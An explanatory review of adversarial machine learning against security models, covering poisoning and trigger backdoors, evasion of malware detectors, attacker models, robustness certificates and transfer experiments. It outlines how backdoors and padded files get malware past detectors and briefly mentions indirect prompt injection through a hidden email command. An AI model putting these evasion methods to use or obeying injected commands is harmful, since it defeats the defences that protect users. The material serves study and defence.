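# What attack feasibility studies show about the robustness of machine learning models used in cybersecurity

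## Models, attackers and what a feasibility study can show

A malware detector is a program that decides whether a file is safe to run. Many detectors now use machine learning. Their developers label a large collection of programs as malicious or benign, then run an algorithm that adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match the labels. This function is the model, which then scores files that nobody has labelled. Security teams use similar models to detect phishing pages and network intrusions, and a few models choose actions, such as which machine on a network to scan next.

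People who write malware want detection models to classify it as benign, and they may alter it to get that result. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such deliberate manipulation. Much of its evidence comes from feasibility studies, which test whether an attacker could carry out an attack under stated conditions. How much these studies show about a model's robustness, meaning its ability to keep doing its job under attack, depends on the model, the attacker and the test.

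Coercion means using any method to make a model produce an output or take an action that serves the adversary. The word appears in Colon's *Measuring the Efficacy of Black-Box Attacks*, a feasibility study that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran in fiscal year 2021. Most researchers use narrower terms for particular methods.

One way to attack a model is through its training data. Vendors retrain detectors on new files, some of which may come from platforms where anyone, including malware authors, can submit samples. Corrupting the data a model learns from is called poisoning, and the term also covers corrupting the rewards when a model learns from rewards instead of labels. An attacker can use poisoning to plant a backdoor by teaching the model to associate a harmless-looking string of bytes, the trigger, with the label "benign". The attacker later adds the trigger to any file that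 needs to get past the detector. The model works as before on files without the trigger, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input and leaves the trained model alone. A malware author might pad a file with code copied from a popular game until its score drops far enough for the detector to label it benign. Attackers can also probe a detector by submitting files and using the verdicts to choose the next change. Probing does not itself alter any verdict, but it makes it much easier to find changes that evade detection.

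A model's attack surface is all the points at which an adversary can influence or probe it. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) included the whole pipeline in that surface, from collecting data and converting it into numbers to the model itself and whatever acts on its output. On this view, the software that unpacks a compressed file before scoring is as much a part of the attack surface as the model.

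High accuracy on test files offers little protection against attackers. Kegelmeyer (2017), in *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning*, traced the weakness to two assumptions behind ordinary training, that future data will resemble the training data and that the training labels are true. An attacker can violate the first through evasion and the second by tampering with labels. In learning theory, training aims to minimise the expected loss, $r(h) = E_{(x,y)\sim D}[l_h(x,y)]$, which is the average error of the model $h$ over items $x$ with true labels $y$ drawn from some natural distribution $D$. Papernot and colleagues pointed out that this average can be low even when the model is badly wrong about items that $D$ hardly ever produces. If one test file in 100,000 is of some unusual kind, a model can misjudge every such file and lose only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy, but an attacker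 can produce such files on purpose.

### Classes of model

Linear models are the simplest in common use. A linear model multiplies each feature, a number measured from the item being classified, by a learned weight, then adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Spam filtering is a standard use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that researchers had shown by 2004 how to get messages past linear spam filters.

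A nearest-neighbour model stores its training examples and gives a new item the majority label of the examples most similar to it. An analyst might use one to assign a new sample to a known malware family.

A decision tree classifies an item through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, such as whether a file exceeds a certain size. A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest trains trees on different random samples of the data and combines their votes. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Ensembles work well on tables of measurements, and data about programs and network flows often come in that form.

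Neural networks pass their input through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers. They can take fairly raw input, such as the bytes of a file or a screenshot of a suspected phishing page. Their output usually varies smoothly with the input, so anyone who has a copy of the network can compute its gradient, which measures how the score would respond to a small change in each input value. Many well-known attacks follow the gradient towards the verdict the attacker wants. A tree ensemble's output changes in jumps, so it has no gradient to follow. This rules out the simplest gradient methods, but attackers can still search in many other ways.

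A reinforcement learning agent learns a policy for choosing actions. At each step it receives a description of its surroundings (the state), picks an action, and gets a number (the reward). Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward over time as large as possible. Papernot and colleagues gave the example of an intrusion detector that can shut down part of a network and whose rewards are based on indicators such as processor load and free memory. An attacker who can influence those indicators can affect what the agent learns.

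Large language models learn to predict text and, with further training, to follow written instructions. Scientists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have built ALOHA, a generative AI system for cyber defence, according to Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* (2026). Reproducing a known attack for study can take a team of experts weeks or months, and ALOHA should shorten that time. Its developers suggest feeding it, for example, the entire leaked playbook of the Conti ransomware group, according to AFCEA, a defence communications association. Language models receive instructions and data through a single channel, so a model that reads a hostile email to summarise it may treat a sentence in the email as a command.

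NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks on all these models by the type of system, the life-cycle stage when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The table lists the attack types that matter most for security models, with an example of each.

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker controls | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Inputs, sometimes with queries | A malicious file scores as benign |
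| Availability poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | False alarms become so common that staff switch the detector off |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | One chosen file passes |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training and deployment | Training data and later inputs | Any file that carries the trigger passes |
| Model poisoning | Training or supply | The model's parameters | A downloaded model arrives with a backdoor inside |
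| Energy-latency attack | Deployment | Queries | Scanning slows to a crawl |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Documents or pages that the model reads | An assistant obeys a command hidden in an email |

Vassilev and colleagues also cover privacy attacks that extract training data or a copy of the model, and the misuse of generative models by their users. Neither is coercion in the sense above, though a stolen copy of a detector makes an evasion much easier to plan.

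### Describing the attacker

A claim that a model is vulnerable is incomplete without a description of the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kegelmeyer, 2023), a talk at a US Department of Energy conference, lists five things that such a description should include at a minimum: the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities, costs and strategy. For the malware detector, the goal might be to get one family of ransomware past a particular product. The attacker might know which features such products usually measure but not the model's weights, might be able to add code to the ransomware but not remove any, and might have to buy a licence for the product and spend a week testing. The strategy would then be to add harmless code piece by piece and keep whatever lowers the detector's score.

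Writing down an adversary model tends to expose convenient assumptions. Kegelmeyer used early research on images as his example of an unrealistic attacker. The goal there was to make a neural network misclassify a picture, and the attacker knew every internal parameter and could change any pixel by any amount, as long as a human did not notice. Kegelmeyer contrasted this with an attack on medical scans that he considered proven realistic. Its goal was to have doctors diagnose a particular patient with a lung cancer that did not exist. The attack was still demanding, because the attacker needed expertise in lung scans and had to plant malware on the hospital's system to intercept images. The malware then drew a convincing tumour into the chosen scan. Kegelmeyer advised anyone building a system to spend 1% of the initial budget on writing down an adversary model.

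Older frameworks had fewer parts. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) and *Wild Patterns* (2017) start from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability and derive the best strategy by solving an optimisation problem. This makes attacks precise enough to compute, but it assumes the attacker always finds the optimum. It also has no separate place for the resources an attack requires, which in practice may decide whether anyone attempts it. Even a full description can misrepresent real attackers. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) warns that a threat model defines a hypothetical attacker who may have no bearing on the real ones.

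The attacker's knowledge is the assumption that varies most between studies. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's internals and usually its training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to submit inputs and read outputs. A gray-box attacker falls between the two and might, for instance, know which features the model uses and have similar training data but lack the model itself. Such an attacker can train a substitute model and build an attack against it, hoping that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model.

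Researchers disagree about how much white-box results matter for security. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical because real attackers cannot see a deployed model's gradients or submit queries to it. It considers simple blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, the most practical attacks. Kegelmeyer, however, noted that an adversary can sometimes deduce even a privately held model through reverse engineering or a network break-in. An attacker without gradients may also still be able to search for effective changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who follows much the same search procedure as a gradient-based one but picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best. White-box tests therefore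 seem worth running as a worst case, as long as nobody assumes they represent typical criminals.

The success of attackers without inside knowledge depends heavily on their query budget, the number of times they can test the target model. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Some of these methods need the model's numerical score, while others need only its verdict. How easily an attacker can make 1,000 queries unnoticed depends on the product. Someone with a copy of an antivirus program on a disconnected computer can run 1,000 tests in an afternoon without alerting anyone, but 1,000 unusual connections to a monitored company network are much more likely to be noticed.

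### Numbers and working files

Software first measures the file and passes the resulting list of numbers to the model, which never receives the file itself. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) wrote this step as a function $\varphi: \mathcal{Z} \to \mathcal{X}$, where $\mathcal{Z}$ is the problem space of real objects, such as programs, traffic or web pages, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the feature space of numbers.

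An attack in feature space works on the numbers alone. Let $h_i(x)$ be the model's score for class $i$ when it receives the features $x$, and let $t$ be the class the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes

$$f_t(x+\delta) = \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x+\delta) - h_t(x+\delta)$$

as small as possible, within a set of permitted changes. With two classes, $f_t$ is just the margin by which "malicious" beats "benign", and the attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero. For a neural network the gradient points the way.

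For software, the feature mapping $\varphi$ usually has no inverse, because many different programs share the same list of numbers and some lists match no program. An attacker who finds feature values that evade the model may be unable to build a matching file, and has to change the real program and check the resulting features. Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on this search. The attacker can use only certain transformations, such as adding code. The changed program must still do what the original did, which researchers check with a suite of tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. The result must look plausible to a human who inspects it. It must also survive ordinary preprocessing. For example, an attack that lowers the score by declaring permissions an Android app never uses will fail if the defender strips out unused permissions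 first.

Real changes to a program also change features the attacker wasn't targeting. Code transplanted from a harmless app to add one useful feature brings its other features with it, and these side-effect features can raise or lower the model's score.

Feature-space results can therefore overstate or understate how vulnerable a model is. A successful attack may not correspond to any working program. An attack may also fail only because the researchers capped the size of the change. Studies of images use such caps to keep a picture looking the same, but a malware author could add a megabyte of unused code without anyone caring. Pierazzi and colleagues found these caps less relevant for attacks on real objects.

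### Thresholds and prepared opponents

A detection rate is informative only alongside a false-positive rate, because any detector can catch all malware by flagging every file. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives a company that scans a million harmless files a day 1,000 false alarms. Researchers therefore fix the false-positive rate, find the score threshold that produces it, and report the share of malware that scores above the threshold. Attack results also depend on the threshold, so they are incomplete without the false-positive rate. For example, a change that lowers a malicious file's score from 0.95 to 0.60 evades a detector with a threshold of 0.7 but fails against one with a threshold of 0.5, even if the two models are identical.

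Researchers testing a defence also have to state whether the attacker knew about it. An attack designed with that knowledge is called adaptive. The standard cautionary example is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year and circumvented seven. Those seven had disrupted the gradient that existing attacks relied on but had not removed the model's errors, so an attack that found the errors another way could still succeed. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked examples with their correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few approaches that have held up against stronger attacks, though it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary data.

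### What follows from a success or a failure

Suppose researchers modify a piece of ransomware, confirm that it still encrypts a disk, and find that a detector scores it as benign. One such success proves that the detector can be evaded under the conditions of the test, even if its average accuracy is high.

A successful attack in a feasibility study does not show how often the attack works. The researchers may have needed three attempts or three thousand, so a useful report includes the number of attempts. Even a measured success rate of 90% applies only to their attack on their sample of files, and it does not measure how often criminals try similar attacks. Attacks can transfer to other models, but researchers have to test this for the models in question, because an attack on a neural network may have no effect on a tree ensemble trained on the same data.

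A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. Herley (2016) pointed out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that, throughout computer security, an observation can show that a system is insecure but no observation can show that it is secure. He mentions using a six-character password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, which could mean that the password is safe or that nobody has tried to guess it yet.

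A failed attack can still support a narrower claim about the highest success rate that attack is likely to have. If an attack has a true success rate of $p$, the chance that it fails in all of 200 independent attempts is $(1-p)^{200}$. That chance drops to 5% when $p$ reaches about 1.5%, so after 200 failures we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than that. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at $3/n$ after $n$ trials without an event, provided that $n$ is above 30. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials that record no harm, and adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm.

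The 1.5% limit applies only to the attack that the testers ran; a better attack could succeed more often. The limit also assumes that the 200 attempts were independent. If the files were small variants of ten original programs, and variants of one program nearly always pass or fail together, the test is closer to ten attempts, and the same formula gives a limit of about 26%. Even a low success rate per file may not be enough to protect a defender whose opponent needs to get through only once. If the true rate were 0.5%, a test of 200 files would produce no successes more than a third of the time, yet an attacker who sent 1,000 files would expect about five to pass.

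A benchmark is one of three kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse with a feasibility study. It runs a fixed set of attacks on several models under common rules, so the models can be ranked by how well they withstand those attacks. Adversarial machine learning has few reliable benchmarks, and Vassilev and colleagues complain that results from different papers routinely cannot be compared because their assumptions and methods differ.

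Feasibility is only one part of a risk estimate, which combines how far an event threatens a system with how severe the outcome would be. Herley objects to the habit in security of treating what can happen and what will happen as the same. A detector that attackers with its source code defeat in 90% of attempts may well carry less risk than one that attackers with a free tool defeat in 5% of attempts.

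A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set alters a model's decision. Unlike testing, it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only if they stay inside the set. Herley observed that formal proofs of security must start from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. If a proof wrongly assumes that attackers cannot make some change, a single observed attack that succeeds by making it shows that the assumption is false.

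## What can be proved about each class of model

A certificate covers a stated set of changes, usually all those up to a given size in feature space. Size can be measured by the $L_0$, $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ distance. The $L_0$ distance counts the features that differ, the $L_2$ distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and the $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single feature. A guarantee under one measure does not automatically hold under another. The class of model largely determines how much computation a certificate takes and how large a change it can cover.

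### Linear models

In symbols, a linear model labels an item malicious if $w\cdot x+b$ is positive, where $w$ holds the weights and $b$ sets the threshold. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker needs a change $\delta$ that cancels the score, so $w\cdot\delta = -(w\cdot x+b)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits what a change of a given length can achieve: $|w\cdot\delta| \le \|w\|\,\|\delta\|$. Putting the two together gives

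$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|}.$$

The formula is exact because an attacker who moves straight towards the boundary has to cover this distance and no more, so nobody has to run an attack to find it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a two-class linear classifier is already certifiable.

Many features in security models are either on or off, such as whether a program imports a certain function, so an attacker cannot change them partway. Suppose four such features are on in a malicious file, and the file's score is 5.5 above the threshold. Switching a feature off lowers the score by that feature's weight. If the weights are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the attacker can switch off the two heaviest features, which lowers the score by 6, and the file passes. If the weights are all 2, their total is the same, but the attacker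 has to switch off three features to lower the score by 6.

In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) saw the same effect in trained models. They compared two linear models that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s, both with a 1.5% error rate. One had been trained in a way that concentrated its weight on fewer pixels, and it was considerably easier to evade.

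Uneven weights are sometimes better, though. If the attacker cannot switch off the feature with weight 4 without breaking the program, the uneven model cannot be evaded through these features, because the other three weights add up to only 4. If the attacker cannot switch off one feature of the even model, switching off the other three is still enough to evade it. Spreading the weight evenly makes sense when the defender doesn't know which features are hard to change.

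The formula applies to a linear model that has already been trained, but a defender also has to train a good one. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives a learning algorithm for linear classification problems whose data follow certain single-peaked distributions, such as the Gaussian. Under a standard complexity assumption, the algorithm comes with a procedure that can confirm robustness at any given point. The check takes roughly $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ steps for $d$ features and an error tolerance of $\varepsilon$. With 100 features and a tolerance of 0.1, that would be about $10^{200}$ steps, so for now the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

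### Nearest neighbours

When a nearest-neighbour model uses a single neighbour, the triangle inequality guarantees that a correctly classified item stays correctly classified if it moves a short enough distance. Let $a$ be the distance from the item to the closest training example with the correct label, and $b$ the distance to the closest example with the opposite label. Moving the item by a distance $s$ increases $a$ by at most $s$ and reduces $b$ by at most $s$. The decision therefore stays correct as long as $a+s<b-s$, or $s<(b-a)/2$. For example, a malware sample at distance 1 from the nearest malware training example and 5 from the nearest harmless one is still classified as malware after any change shorter than 2.

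This guarantee is of little use where malicious and benign examples lie close together. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) proved that if the number of neighbours $k$ stays fixed as the training set grows, the distance from an item to the nearest input with a different verdict shrinks to zero wherever both labels are possible, provided the label probabilities vary continuously. With enough data, some point very near the item will have $k$ neighbours that all happen to be malicious, and another will have $k$ that all happen to be benign. Accuracy can remain high even as robustness in these mixed regions vanishes. If the best possible classifier errs on 5% of items, a single-neighbour model approaches 90.5% accuracy with unlimited data.

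Using more neighbours averages out these chance clusters. Wang and colleagues proved that when $k$ grows on the order of $\sqrt{dn\log n}$, for $n$ training examples with $d$ features, the model becomes about as robust as the Bayes optimal classifier, an ideal classifier that knows the true probabilities and picks the more likely label. Ignoring constant factors, a million training files with 100 features would need about 37,000 neighbours. Wang and colleagues consider such values too high to use, and they leave open whether robustness requires them.

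Their practical alternative uses one neighbour but first deletes training examples until those with opposite labels are more than a chosen distance apart, keeping the examples whose labels and surroundings are clear. The method's guarantee holds in dense regions with very large samples. In experiments, it beat ordinary nearest neighbours on two-dimensional synthetic data and on a table of seven physical measurements of shellfish. On images with 784 pixels, it did slightly worse against small changes. Security data often have hundreds or thousands of features, so they are closer in dimension to the images. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, the robustness of these models depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary.

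### Tree ensembles

Each path through a decision tree limits the values of some features, so each leaf corresponds to a box in feature space, and every input in that box gets the leaf's label. The smallest change that lets an item evade a single tree is therefore the distance from the item to the nearest box with the opposite label. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this distance can be computed in time proportional to the size of the tree.

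Tree ensembles are much harder, because a change that makes one tree give the wrong answer may push another back towards the right one. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any input gets a positive score is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for every ensemble would therefore also solve a large family of other problems that have no known fast general method.

The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into trees. The puzzle is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a set, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". Each clause becomes one tree, which adds 1 to the score if the clause is true and subtracts the total number of clauses if it is false. With 13 clauses, a choice that satisfies them all scores 13, while a single false clause brings the score down to at most 12 − 13 = −1. Finding an input with a positive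 score therefore solves the puzzle.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and the search for the smallest evasion may be easier on ensembles trained on real data. Kantchelian and colleagues expressed this search as a mixed integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A commercial solver solved this program for a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees and a random forest of 80 trees, both trained to tell images of 2s from 6s. Each model misclassified at most 0.25% of test images, but tiny changes to the images were enough to flip its answers.

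The same team then hardened the boosted model by adding evading images to its training data in every round. This time the solver was still searching after a day, and an unfinished search does not prove that a model is robust. An attacker had to alter more pixels than before, but when the attacker could make small changes across the whole image, the hardened model was easier to evade than the original.

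Later methods save time by computing a lower bound on the distance to the nearest evasion, rather than the exact distance. An input lands in one leaf of every tree, so the boxes of those leaves must overlap. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, the whole group shares a common region. Chen and colleagues used this property to turn verification into a search through a graph that links overlapping leaves. On an ensemble of 200 trees that recognised digits, their method took 12.6 seconds per image, against about 10 minutes for the exact solver. It certified 78% of the test images against changes of up to 0.2 in every pixel. However, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that verification time grew exponentially with model size and that random forests took about ten times as long to verify as boosted trees.

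A defender can also train only ensembles that are easy to verify. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) explain the idea with three voting trees whose thresholds on one feature are 10, 12 and 17. The item's value is 11, and the attacker can change it by up to 2. Lowering the value to 10 makes one tree vote wrongly and raising it above 12 makes another vote wrongly, but no value does both, so the majority stays correct. Checking the trees separately would wrongly count two of the three as lost. Calzavara and colleagues rule out such conflicts by requiring thresholds on the same feature in different trees to differ by more than twice the permitted change. Attacks on different trees then use different features, and the verifier can add them up. Verification took seconds on ordinary hardware.

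Boosted trees add up scores instead of votes, which complicates the sum. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) proved that well-spaced boosted ensembles can still be verified quickly when the attacker faces an $L_\infty$ limit. Changing one feature then doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others, so the attacker can reach the best available leaf in every tree at once. Under the other distance measures, the features share a single limit, and deciding how to divide it among them is NP-hard again, although their algorithm for that case ran quickly in their experiments.

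### Neural networks

Exact verification is NP-complete for a common type of neural network too, as Chen and colleagues note. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Their own approach, randomised smoothing, uses only the network's outputs. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and returns the label that the network gives most often.

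Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the majority label stays the same for every change with an $L_2$ length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

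The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, A and B. The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and an attacker who changes the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud by $\delta$. The defender knows only that the network gives label A to a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. The worst network consistent with that fact labels everything B beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the cloud's original centre. Label A keeps its majority until the centre reaches this boundary, so the decision is safe while $\|\delta\|<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which again gives 0.64 in the example.

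Since such a worst-case network could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone. If the base model is linear, the radius equals the distance $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|$ given earlier. For a real network the defender has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, $p_A$ is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.37 at $\sigma=0.5$. More noise would extend the radius but also hide more of the information the network needs.

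Gaussian noise doesn't work for files, because adding 0.3 to a byte is meaningless and inserting one byte shifts all the bytes after it. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) uses random deletion instead. It deletes each byte with probability $p_{del}$, classifies what is left with the base model, and takes a vote over many repetitions. Its certificates use edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into another.

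Suppose an attacker overwrites $r$ bytes. With probability $p_{del}^{\,r}$, random deletion removes all of them, and what remains could just as well have come from the original file. If a share $\mu$ of the votes on the original said "malicious", the altered file must keep a share of at least $\mu-1+p_{del}^{\,r}$. Huang and colleagues proved that the same bound covers any mixture of $r$ insertions, deletions and substitutions. The verdict is safe as long as the bound stays at or above one half, so the certified number of edits is

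$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\mu)}{\log p_{del}} \right\rfloor.$$

If the method deletes 99.5% of bytes and 99% of the votes are for "malicious", the certificate covers 134 edits. A unanimous vote would raise that only to 138. On one set of Windows programs, Huang and colleagues certified a median of 137 bytes at this deletion rate, about 0.06% of the file, with a modest loss of accuracy. Moving the voting threshold in favour of "malicious" raised the median for malware to as much as 582 bytes.

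The same team ran a set of rules for YARA, a widely used tool that searches files for known patterns, and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. An attacker could evade the matching rule by editing those bytes, but the edits would not change the verdict of a smoothed model with a certificate of that size.

De-randomised smoothing cuts the file into fixed-size chunks instead, classifies each chunk separately and takes a majority vote. As Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) explain in *EXE-Bench*, a comparison of malware detectors, the resulting certificates involve no random sampling and hold if the winning label leads by a large enough margin. If an attacker can alter at most ten chunks, for example, a lead of more than twenty votes is safe, because each altered chunk can move one vote from the winner to the other label, cutting the lead by two.

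### Accuracy, robustness and training data

Unlike certificates, which assess one model at a time, some theorems apply to every model that could be trained on a given kind of data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a classification problem in which very high accuracy rules out robustness. One feature agrees with the true label 95% of the time. Another $d$ features are only weakly informative, and each follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on $+\eta$ for one class and $-\eta$ for the other. A model that averages the weak features is over 99% accurate once $\eta$ reaches $3/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.03 when $d$ is 10,000. An attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta$, or 0.06 in this example, can make all the weak features look as if they came from the other class.

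Tsipras and colleagues proved that any model with at least 99% ordinary accuracy on this problem has at most 19% accuracy under the attack. The strong feature is misleading for 5% of items. A model that is wrong on at most 1% of all items can be wrong on at most a fifth of these, so it must usually rely on the faint features when they disagree with the strong one. The attack makes the other 95% of items look exactly like the misleading ones, so the model gets at most a fifth of them right, or 19% of all items. More training data would not raise this limit. A model that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

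The theorem shows only that such data can exist, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, states it in that limited form. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objected that the attack is not a proper adversarial example, since the altered item most probably does belong to the other class. The objection is reasonable for images, where enough changes to a picture of a cat eventually produce a picture of a dog. It has less force for malware, because a program that steals passwords is still malicious even when every measurement of it looks harmless.

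Another reply, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), examined real datasets. It found that the classes in standard image benchmarks are far enough apart for a model to be both accurate and robust, and concluded that the trade-off on them is not intrinsic.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied models that can draw any boundary between two classes. They proved that training against changes of size $\varepsilon$ moves the boundary away from the most accurate one by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the most accurate boundary is smooth. The proof requires class densities that vary continuously and cross cleanly at the boundary. The bound covers how far the boundary moves, not how many items the model gets wrong.

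This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because that theorem assumes that one feature is not continuous and that the attacker can shift each faint feature by the full distance between the class averages. It also doesn't provide a practical method, because the version for finite data needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. For ten features and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is at least $10^{15}$ examples, ignoring constants.

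The result is the opposite for a less flexible type of model. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studied a simplified version of the architecture behind language models, on data drawn from overlapping bell curves. Except in one special case, adversarial training left these models with a fixed amount of extra error on ordinary inputs, even with unlimited data. None of these theorems covers malware data directly. But malware detectors combine many weak clues, and attackers can often change many of them at once, so malware detection seems closer to the construction by Tsipras and colleagues than to the well-separated image benchmarks.

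Robustness can also require more data, even when a robust and accurate model exists. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed two classes that form overlapping Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, with the overlap chosen so that a single training example is enough to learn a model with 1% error. To keep the error that low when an attacker can shift every feature by a small constant amount, a learner needs up to about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples. No learning algorithm can succeed with much less data, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) gives the minimum ratio as $\sqrt{d}/\log d$. For 10,000 features, a learner would need between 11 and 100 times as much data, again leaving out constants.

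The gap depends on the data and the model. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the Gaussian clouds with features that take only the values +1 and −1, linear models still needed many more examples, but a model that first rounded each feature to +1 or −1 did not, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. Malware features are often on/off too, but rounding is unlikely to help a defender much, because a malware author who adds an imported function switches the feature completely, and rounding can't undo that.

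### Changes too large to certify

Most of these guarantees assume small changes to the input, but malware authors can make large ones. Ponte and colleagues therefore test detectors against attacks that inject megabytes of data.

Extending the existing certificates that far is not realistic. For random deletion to certify a majority vote against a million inserted bytes, $p_{del}^{\,1{,}000{,}000}$ would have to be at least one half, so the method would have to delete more than 99.9999% of the bytes. The base model would then see, on average, less than one byte of a one-megabyte program. Voting by chunks has a similar problem, because a megabyte of harmless code adds its own chunks, which can outvote the original ones. Linear models are no safer if they give a negative weight to some feature that an attacker can increase without limit, such as a count of harmless-looking strings. The attacker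 can keep increasing that feature until the program crosses the decision boundary, even if the boundary is far away.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) limits the kinds of change an attacker can make, but not the size of those changes. If attackers can only increase the measured features, a file that a monotonic classifier labels malicious keeps that label however much they add, because the classifier's suspicion score never falls when a feature rises.

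## Laboratory comparisons of model classes

Robustness certificates for different model classes rarely cover the same kinds of input changes, so they cannot be used to rank the classes. Experiments such as benchmarks can rank them, but the rankings disagree. Much of the disagreement comes from which features the models use and which of those the attacker can change.

### Attacks that transfer between classes

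*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) reports an early comparison on images of handwritten digits. The team trained a neural network, a decision tree, a single-neighbour model and two linear models, logistic regression and a support vector machine. A sixth model, an ensemble, took a vote among these five. For each of the five, the team altered images until they fooled that model, then counted how many also fooled the other models.

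Images built against logistic regression transferred especially well. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of them and the decision tree 87.42%. The decision tree was the most vulnerable model overall, with error rates between 47.20% and 89.29% depending on which model the images were built against. The neural network was the most resistant, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%, and the nearest-neighbour model was also fairly resistant. Voting was only a partial defence, since the ensemble still misclassified up to 44.14% of the images.

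The low end of the neural network's range may be partly due to the attack on decision trees, which finds a nearby leaf with a different label and changes only the pixels that lead there. The total change averaged 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the attacks on the neural network and the linear models, so these images were less likely to fool other models. The neural network was also convolutional, a design meant for images, so its advantage may not carry over to tables of network measurements.

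Attacks also transferred between models of the same class. Papernot and colleagues split the training images into five separate sets and trained one model of each class on each set. More than 94% of the images that fooled one logistic regression model fooled the others. For neural networks the figure was at least 49%, and the remaining classes were more resistant.

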